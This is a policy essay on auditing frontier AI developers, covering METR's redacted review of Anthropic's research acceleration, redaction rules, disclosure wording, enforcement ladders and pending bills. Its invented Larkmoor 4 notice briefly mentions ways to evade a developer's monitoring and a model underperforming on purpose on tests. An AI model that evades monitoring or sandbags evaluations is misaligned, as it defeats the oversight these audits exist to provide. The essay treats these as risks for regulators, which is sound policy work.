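METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports some disagreement within the METR team.

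The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capability index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for this lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

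METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace exactly doubled, AI would have added 80% of the old rate and everything else 20%. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, although AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

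Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on it. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted items include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR added that it might lose access in future if it criticised the redactions.

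Two weeks earlier, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had published another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole document. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing, but they had seen only the company's internal risk report. When evaluators see little, their review contains little to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness.

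### What a reader can and cannot check

Readers can compare METR's analyses and see that the result depends on which models they include. According to Mowshowitz, an earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at about 1.7, and adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Nobody outside the company can rerun the tests on those models. The claims about the 80% share and the absence of bottlenecks are even harder to check, because they rest on judgment about evidence that Anthropic removed. For those claims, the public can rely only on METR's reputation and Anthropic's broad agreement.

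An error of a few percent could matter a great deal here because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup in progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup.

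Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

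METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

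Anthropic's public statement in August was arguably accurate, but it would have led readers to believe the company was safely below the threshold when its private estimates fell on both sides of it. A developer or auditor should therefore have to publish the estimate and its range, rather than only "not crossed", whenever the range comes near a threshold.

### Who may black out what

*UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic on November 27 for the full METR report or a reason for each redaction. Anthropic refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, called the material highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes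 it hard for others to verify METR's work". In a letter of the same title, sent that day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Byrne's request is reasonable, because a reason for withholding something from the public is not always a reason for withholding it from a committee that reads it in private. Each extra reader increases the risk of a leak, and a parliamentary committee may lack the technical staff to understand what it receives. But only Anthropic has had the power to weigh those points. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the report for the same reason.

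A statute should give the decision to the audit body. The developer could propose redactions, each with a written reason, on four grounds:

- The passage would help someone cause serious harm.
- It would expose a weakness in security that the developer has not yet fixed.
- It would reveal a specific technique that a rival could copy.
- It would identify an employee or customer.

Embarrassment, a fall in the share price and the prospect of a lawsuit would not be valid reasons to withhold information under these rules. The justification "could accelerate other AI developers" would be too vague, so Anthropic would have to name the technique at risk. It could probably justify withholding how it made training more efficient, but would find it harder to justify withholding a single figure for the size of the gain.

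The statute could borrow its notice procedure from US freedom-of-information practice. Since 1987, Executive Order 12600 has generally required federal agencies to warn a company before releasing its confidential commercial information, consider its objections and explain in writing if they reject them. An AI developer might get five working days to mark up a draft, and the audit body might get three to respond. No one should be able to redact the fact that a model has crossed a threshold, its score and range, the auditor's opinion, or the list of access that the developer refused.

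Either the developer or the auditor could then appeal to a reviewer with security clearance, and after that to a court. The auditor needs this right because the public cannot challenge the removal of something it has never seen. A disputed passage would stay hidden during the appeal, but the audit body would publish everything else on time.

For each redaction, the published report should state the reason, the approximate length, whether the conclusion depends on the hidden text, and when the redaction expires. Redactions for trade secrets could lapse after a year unless the developer renews them, since methods in this field become outdated quickly. The audit body could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report alongside the redacted version. When it later releases the hidden passages, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had altered the text.

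The law must set out these rules before developers hand anything over. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing trade secrets it had promised to keep. Companies that submitted data when the law already allowed disclosure had no such claim.

### Numbers that a company defines for itself

Much of what the public knows about AI's role in AI research comes from what *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls "patchy, voluntary releases". Anthropic tried to make such releases more regular on September 17, 2026, when it published a snapshot of its own results on the three measures it proposed (AI's share of research, oversight of agents and allocation of compute).

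The figure that drew the most attention was the 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The word "leads" raises concern because AI that leads makes more of the important decisions, such as which direction research should take, whereas AI that collaborates helps people with their work (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The second measure matters because agents now hand dozens of tasks to other agents, which makes their work harder for people to follow.

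A share like 26% depends heavily on the unit. Suppose a company has 100 projects and AI leads 26 of them. If each of those takes one hour and each of the other 74 takes ten, AI leads 26% of the projects but only 3% of the hours. If the lengths are reversed, it leads 78% of the hours. The company could therefore report a fall by changing its unit from one year to the next, even if nothing had changed in the laboratory.

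Readers may also compare numbers that measure different things. OpenAI's 46% is the share of certain delegated tasks that its agents finished unaided, so it does not show that OpenAI has automated more than Anthropic. People already base forecasts on these figures. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. If "leads" turned out to mean something looser than Todd assumed, his forecast would fail even if Anthropic had reported its data honestly.

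Anthropic wants outside evaluators to check the three measures. It describes compute as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. But Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic planned a check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, then dropped it partway through METR's assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. An auditor could do such a check using compute accounting.

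The audit body should write one definition of each measure for all developers and publish the totals behind every percentage. When it changes a definition, it should report figures under both the old and new definitions for a year. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes a longer list of measures, warns that no single one tracks automation perfectly and that some may be too sensitive to share with anyone but governments and auditors. A regulator could help to test the 26% by collecting confidential data on how researchers divide their time and how much a company spends on equipment compared with staff.

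### What bank supervisors publish

Bank supervisors have been deciding what to publish for much longer. In early 2009, investors did not know which large American banks could survive a deeper recession. The Federal Reserve and other regulators estimated how much the 19 largest would lose in such a recession and published the results for each bank on May 7. The estimated losses totaled about $600 billion over two years, and ten of the banks needed to raise about $75 billion between them.

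*The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014), by Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino, found that investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Share prices fell at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected. The paper concluded that the tests had helped calm the panic by supplying information the market lacked. An AI audit body's findings might be informative in a similar way, since outsiders can often guess which developer is ahead but not by how much.

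The 2009 US bank stress tests may have calmed investors partly because the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that could not raise its own. An announcement that a model has crossed a capability threshold should likewise include the steps that will follow, since the news alone would only worry people.

Publishing results can also do harm. Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra argued in 2014 that detailed disclosure of stress test results can lead banks to make decisions just to do well on the test, and can make a run on a weak bank more likely. For years, the Fed withheld the full details of its stress test models, partly to stop banks from arranging their loans to pass. After banking groups sued, it proposed in October 2025 to publish the models. AI auditors have a stronger reason to keep test questions private, because a developer could train a model directly on them.

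Supervisors keep banks' ordinary ratings secret because they fear a bad rating could set off a run, and that examiners and bankers would be less frank if everything they wrote became public. Fear of a run is a weak reason for secrecy in AI, since a model has no depositors, but frankness matters in both fields. The audit body could keep a minor finding private while the developer fixes it, and publish it if it is still open after 90 days. Under that rule, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank would have learned of many of the bank's 31 open findings before it failed.

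### Wording that can survive in court

The First Amendment protects companies from some laws that make them speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a government can generally require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and is neither unjustified nor too burdensome. Courts review other compelled statements more strictly. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against notices that California required pregnancy clinics to give, including one about state services the clinics did not provide.

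Lower courts have been wary of requiring companies to make statements that sound like confessions. In 2015, a federal appeals court struck down a rule requiring some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be DRC conflict free", meaning free of minerals that funded armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2023, another blocked a California cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about whether the warning was true. A compelled statement that a model "threatens humanity" would be vulnerable to both objections.

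In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to write reports on how their products might harm children. The reports were confidential, but the court objected that the law made companies give opinions on a contested subject. Laws that make AI developers publish assessments of catastrophic risk could face a similar challenge.

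| Riskier to require from a developer | Safer |
|---|---|
| "This model could cause a catastrophe." | "This model completed 78% of the test. The legal threshold is 73%." |
| "Our safeguards are inadequate." | "Auditors got past the safeguards in six of 50 attempts." |
| An essay on how the model may harm society | The logs, scores and incident records from which an auditor can form an opinion |

The safest course is for the audit body to publish the notice in its own name, because the First Amendment does not stop a government from stating its own findings. The developer would supply records and measurements. If the law also required a notice on the developer's website, that notice could be one sentence linking to the audit body's page.

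### A sample notice

The company, model and auditor below are invented. The threshold is the one for automated research, set at 73% of a developer's research work.

| Item | Public notice, April 28, 2028 |
|---|---|
| Model | Larkmoor 4, an unreleased model that staff at Larkmoor Systems use for research |
| Finding | The model has crossed the threshold for automated research. |
| Result | It completed 312 of 400 research tasks without help, or 78%. The threshold is 73%. |
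| Uncertainty | Sampling error gives a range of 74% to 82%. The range does not allow for grading mistakes or a model that underperforms on purpose. |
| Test | From April 3 to 14, public staff drew tasks at random from Larkmoor's recent work, giving longer tasks a proportionally higher chance. The test did not cover biology or hacking. |
| Auditor | Tarn Assurance, which the audit body assigned at random and paid from the industry levy. Assurance level: AAL-2. Public staff regraded 80 tasks and agreed with Tarn on 77. |
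| Training compute | Between 10^25 and 10^26 operations |
| Developer's response | Larkmoor believes Tarn passed 11 tasks that the model failed. Failing them would give 75%, with a range of 71% to 79%. Public staff reviewed all 11 and upheld the grades. |
| What happens next | Larkmoor must stop using the model for research until outsiders have reviewed its oversight. |
| Withheld | The text of 380 tasks (trade secrets, until April 28, 2029). The finding depends on them. Two ways to evade Larkmoor's monitoring (security, until fixed or July 27, 2028). The finding does not depend on them. |
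| What readers can check | Twenty full tasks with the model's answers and grades, and a hash of the complete report |
| Next review | July 28, 2028, or sooner if Larkmoor substantially changes the model |

The range comes from the usual formula for the error in a sampled share:

standard error = √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 400) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

The range extends about two standard errors either side of 78%, so even its lower end is just above the threshold. Larkmoor's objection matters because, if the company is right about the 11 tasks, the threshold falls inside the range. The audit body should still print the objection. Testing 1,600 tasks would halve the width of the range, but the model would be doing research during the extra testing.

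A reader can judge whether the 20 tasks resemble real research and whether the grades look fair, but cannot confirm the 78% from them. An outside expert who thought the tasks too easy could explain why in public.

### Races, false comfort and clutter

Anthropic argues for redaction because details could accelerate rivals, and that concern applies to some extent to the notice itself. A company that learns that Larkmoor has automated most of its research knows that the goal is achievable and may hurry to match it. Redacting details cannot prevent this, because the finding itself is what prompts the company to hurry. But rivals often learn such things anyway from products, job moves and companies' own announcements, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much research their models do. Secrecy can also intensify a race. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed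 in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union and pressed for more missiles. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the United States was well ahead.

False comfort is a better-documented danger. The Belgian-French bank Dexia comfortably passed a European stress test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. People could similarly read the absence of a notice about a model as proof that it is safe. To prevent this, the audit body should keep a public list of every covered developer, with the date and subject of each test. A model that nobody has tested for biology would then have a visible blank beside it. Results should be removed from the main list when they expire.

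Critics such as Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), argue that most people ignore mandatory disclosures. California's cancer warnings are so common that shoppers have little reason to read them. An audit body could make the same mistake by issuing a notice for every test. It should reserve notices for crossed thresholds and failed audits and put everything else in a searchable archive.

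Even a short, clear notice may not change what the public does. A 2003 study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell after Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades. A 2019 reanalysis by Daniel Ho and colleagues attributed the apparent fall largely to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier numbers. A notice about an AI model is probably most useful to a much smaller group who can press the regulator to act, such as journalists, rival experts, insurers, large customers and legislators. One page that gives the figures and clearly marks the gaps is enough for them to start asking questions.

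## Acting when a threshold is crossed or an audit fails

An audit body may have to act when a model reaches a capability threshold, as Larkmoor 4 did in the sample notice, or when an audit finds that a developer made a false claim or lacked a safeguard that the law required. Reaching a threshold may be nobody's fault, because a company can report everything honestly and still build a model that needs stronger safeguards.

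When a model crosses a capability threshold, precautions are needed while someone checks the safeguards. Fining the company for the crossing would only encourage bad testing. A false claim may deserve a fine even if the model is harmless, because the company's next false claim could be about a dangerous model. If Larkmoor had known its score for a month and concealed it, the fine would be for hiding the score.

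### A ladder of responses

The table lists eight responses, from mildest to most severe. The "enforcement official" is someone outside the audit body, such as the secretary of commerce.

| Response | When it fits | Evidence needed | Who decides | How the developer can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Crossed threshold or failed audit | A result or document that a second team has checked | Audit body | Its reply appears beside the finding, and it can ask a court to correct an error |
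| Retest | Either | One credible sign, such as a jump in scores or a tip from staff | Audit body | In writing, while the test goes ahead |
| Corrective plan | Either | A specific weakness in the safeguards | The developer writes the plan and the audit body accepts or rejects it | To the enforcement official, who has 14 days to answer |
| Limits on internal use | Either | A credible sign for a short limit, a confirmed finding for a longer one | The statute imposes the short limit during a retest, and a longer one once a threshold is crossed; the official decides other cases | Hearing within five working days |
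| Delayed release | Either | A confirmed dangerous ability and no good evidence that the safeguards hold | Enforcement official | Hearing, then court |
| Fine | Failed audit only | Proof of a false statement or a broken duty | Court | Higher court |
| Court order | A developer defies an earlier step | Proof that the developer disobeyed a lawful order | Judge | Higher court, with the order in force meanwhile |
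| Withdrawal | A dangerous model is already on sale | Strong evidence that narrower limits would fail | Enforcement official for 45 days, then a judge | Immediate hearing, then higher court |

Officials should be able to skip milder responses, because a dangerous model could run for months if they had to try each one first. Silicon Valley Bank similarly kept operating for months while its supervisors prepared an enforcement action. Officials should also choose the narrowest restriction that works. A model that is too good at automating research could still be used to look for security flaws, and a model with dangerous hacking skills could be released first to the people who defend power grids. Sexton recommends this kind of tiered release. Withdrawal works only for models on the developer's own servers, not for downloaded weights.

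Two Supreme Court cases bear on whether a regulator or a court should decide. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that defendants are entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. A fine for a false safety claim is similar enough that Congress should send such cases to a court from the start. Regulators can impose emergency limits more quickly. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court let inspectors halt mining that posed an imminent danger without first holding a hearing, because the law provided for a prompt hearing afterwards.

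### Penalties and blocking powers

| Law or bill | Largest penalty | Power to hold back a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2, 2026) | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can ask a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing |
| California SB 53 (in force) | $1 million per violation | None |
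| New York RAISE Act (takes effect January 1, 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028) | Civil penalties | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | The secretary of commerce can suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |

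Suppose Larkmoor has revenue of $20 billion a year. California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about 26 minutes of sales, while the EU's would be $600 million. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The final version dropped the ban and cut the fines.

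Under the EU act, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer binding commitments. A provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The FRONTIER Act would create the strongest blocking power in the United States. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

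The text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This wording is loose because a catastrophic risk is itself only a "foreseeable and material" chance of disaster. The secretary could argue that the risk is present today even if the disaster is a year away, while a developer would argue that "imminent" has to mean more than that. Congress should settle the question before it reaches a court.

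The bill's deadlines are also tight enough that an order could lapse by accident. A provisional order lasts 45 days at most, and the secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the secretary has five days left to issue the final order. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, so a missed deadline could leave a dangerous model unrestricted.

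At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Until there is a final order, a court could block the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose up to 45 days of business to a mistaken order before a judge considered the evidence.

A fine of $10 million a day is about 18% of daily revenue for a company of Larkmoor's size, so the company might pay it and carry on. Prison is a stronger deterrent, since anyone who willfully violates an order could face up to ten years.

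The emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent some repeats of the Fable 5 episode, but an administration could still restrict a model by citing a different reason, such as espionage.

### The dispute over stronger powers

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and "pacing the frontier". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a two-part newsletter commentary, describes what each would require. Developers would assess a frontier model when they start training or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test it, and the government could block internal training as well as release. Capability thresholds would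 hold back any model whose safety and security had not kept up with its abilities.

Parekh calls the combination close to "a license to train", because an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent risk. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power does not go that far. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He also wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

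The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During the wait, staff may still use the model for safety and security work.

If a company produces a major model every 110 days, a 14-day wait before using the newest one leaves it 96 days to work on its successor. A 60-day wait leaves 50 days, and a 90-day wait leaves 20. The older model can keep working in the meantime, so even a 90-day wait would only slow research down.

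A fixed wait leaves little to lobby over, because nobody has to prove a model dangerous. But the wait can end before anyone has finished checking the model. A better rule would require both a minimum wait and a completed assessment.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January and paused general releases of new frontier models. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the company's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on capability but did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

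Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a much weaker draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable, imminent and as large as the catastrophes that the state laws cover. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that a court could halt a model for 45 days.

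*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out the main objections. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

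Hashim concedes that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, such as its rules on company security and on AI that automates research. Anthropic also has good reason to want a judge involved after what happened to Fable 5. But under the draft, the model could keep running while the department prepared its case and the court heard it. If an official could act first and a judge had to review the order within days, the process would protect against both dangerous models and vindictive officials.

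Anthropic said its draft bill's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas on pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that offering such a weak template was a very bad sign.

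Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than either company. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 but not passed into law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) also reports that Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. A ban leaves officials less room to favour one company, but its effect depends on the list of traits. If the list is too broad, the ban outlaws useful existing systems, and officials have no milder response to fall back on.

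The Trump administration opposes most of this. On November 19, the president told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Earlier that month, he had accepted the idea of guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. The risk of falling behind is a serious argument against long or frequent suspensions, but a much weaker one against notices and retests, which take little of researchers' time. The administration has nonetheless intervened itself, suspending Fable 5 without any statute on AI safety.

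Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Larkmoor 4 from detection to decision

The sample notice covered only the end of the first stage of the Larkmoor case. The full timeline assumes that the model passed a test in January 2028 and that staff then began using it for research.

| Date in 2028 | Days since detection | Event |
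|---|---|---|
| March 1 | –19 | Larkmoor gives the model better research tools. Nobody retests it. |
| March 20 | 0 | An embedded evaluator sees it finish tasks that it failed in January and alerts the audit body. |
| March 22 | 2 | The body orders a retest and tells Larkmoor to keep its logs. |
| April 3–14 | 14–25 | Testers run 400 research tasks. |
| April 18 | 29 | Larkmoor receives the draft finding. |
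| April 25 | 36 | Larkmoor disputes 11 grades and proposes redactions. |
| April 28 | 39 | The body upholds the grades and publishes the notice. Larkmoor must stop using the model for research. |
| May 1–30 | 42–71 | Outside reviewers examine Larkmoor's oversight. |
| June 16 | 88 | Larkmoor finishes fixing two ways around its monitoring. |
| June 23 | 95 | After checking the fixes, the enforcement official lets research resume, with weekly checks. |

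Everyone in this example acts reasonably, but the model works on research for 58 days after its upgrade, 39 of them after someone noticed the problem. The first delay occurs because new tools did not trigger a test. Amodei's waiting period would not have helped, because Larkmoor had improved an old model instead of training a new one. Another 12 days pass between the order and the first test while staff draw the tasks and arrange access. The audit body could shorten that by keeping a testing environment ready at each developer. The ten days between the draft and the notice are harder to cut because they protect Larkmoor's right to reply.

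The ladder's short limit on internal use would reduce the danger throughout these steps. The model would have spent 21 days on research after the upgrade, instead of 58, if the retest order had automatically barred it from research on March 22. If the model had then passed, Larkmoor would have lost about four weeks of its research help.

Stopping the model does not undo its work. In 58 days, its agents could have written much of the training code for Larkmoor 5 and generated some of its training data. The audit body should use the logs to list every job the model started, and have people review the code and data before the company uses them in a successor.

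The FRONTIER Act covers only part of this problem. Unless the suspension order says otherwise, it would also apply to models developed afterwards that were trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. A successor trained before the order would not be covered unless the secretary named it. A successor that used the suspended model's code but none of its data might not be covered either.

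### Weighing the two errors

An official can hold back a safe model or let a dangerous one proceed. In a simple calculation, holding the model back is worthwhile when:

chance that the model is dangerous > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

*C* is the cost of holding back a safe model and *L* is the loss if a dangerous one proceeds. Suppose a suspension costs the company and its users $10 million a day, and the loss would be $1 billion, the figure for property damage in the state laws. A seven-day suspension is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 7%. The chance must be above 31% to justify 45 days and above 47% to justify 90 days. If the loss would be $10 billion, a 90-day suspension is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 8%.

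The calculation assumes that the suspension prevents the whole loss, but a short suspension does so only if officials use the time to find and fix the problem. The calculation also uses a more precise chance of danger than anyone can estimate. Even so, it shows why officials can impose a brief limit on weaker evidence than a long one, and why they should require less evidence as the possible harm grows.

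Suspending a model completely could reduce security as well as sales, because flaws it would have found could stay open to attackers. Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Parekh reports that Anthropic's models did much of the finding. This is a good reason to exempt defensive work from a suspension.

Officials may also fear approving a dangerous model more than delaying a useful one. If a model they approved causes a disaster, the public will know who made the decision, while few people will notice a cure that arrived a year late. Critics of drug regulation have made this complaint for decades. Deadlines can help, but they can also lead to mistakes. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, although agency staff disputed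 the data. An AI audit body that runs out of time should be able to request one short extension, if it publishes its reasons, so that it does not have to guess.

### Separating audit from enforcement

A developer can ignore an auditor who has no sanctions behind them. The voluntary White House accord has this weakness, unlike Gujarat's pollution audits.

If auditors had a veto, a company with billions of dollars at stake would send its lawyers and lobbyists to them, and might ask politicians to call them. Auditors might then demand near-certainty before reporting anything bad, because every bad result would stop a product. They could also lose the trust of engineers who would otherwise tell them about small problems early.

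Separating auditing from enforcement lets auditors report a score without also deciding what happens to the company. American aviation has long divided the work this way. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but only the FAA can impose them. The board can therefore criticise the FAA, and the law requires the transportation secretary to answer its recommendations within 90 days.

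Having one agency investigate and another regulate delays action and sometimes prevents it. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, killing 230 people, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that same year that airlines keep explosive vapour out of fuel tanks. The FAA issued a final rule in 2008, 12 years later. Each agency also needs its own experts, and each can blame the other when something goes wrong.

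AI models change too fast for a 90-day response deadline. The enforcement official should have ten working days to accept or reject a recommendation to restrict a model, and should publish the reasons. Any temporary restriction already in force would continue during that time, up to a total of 45 days. If the official did not respond, the restriction would lapse and the audit body would publish the unanswered recommendation with the official's name.
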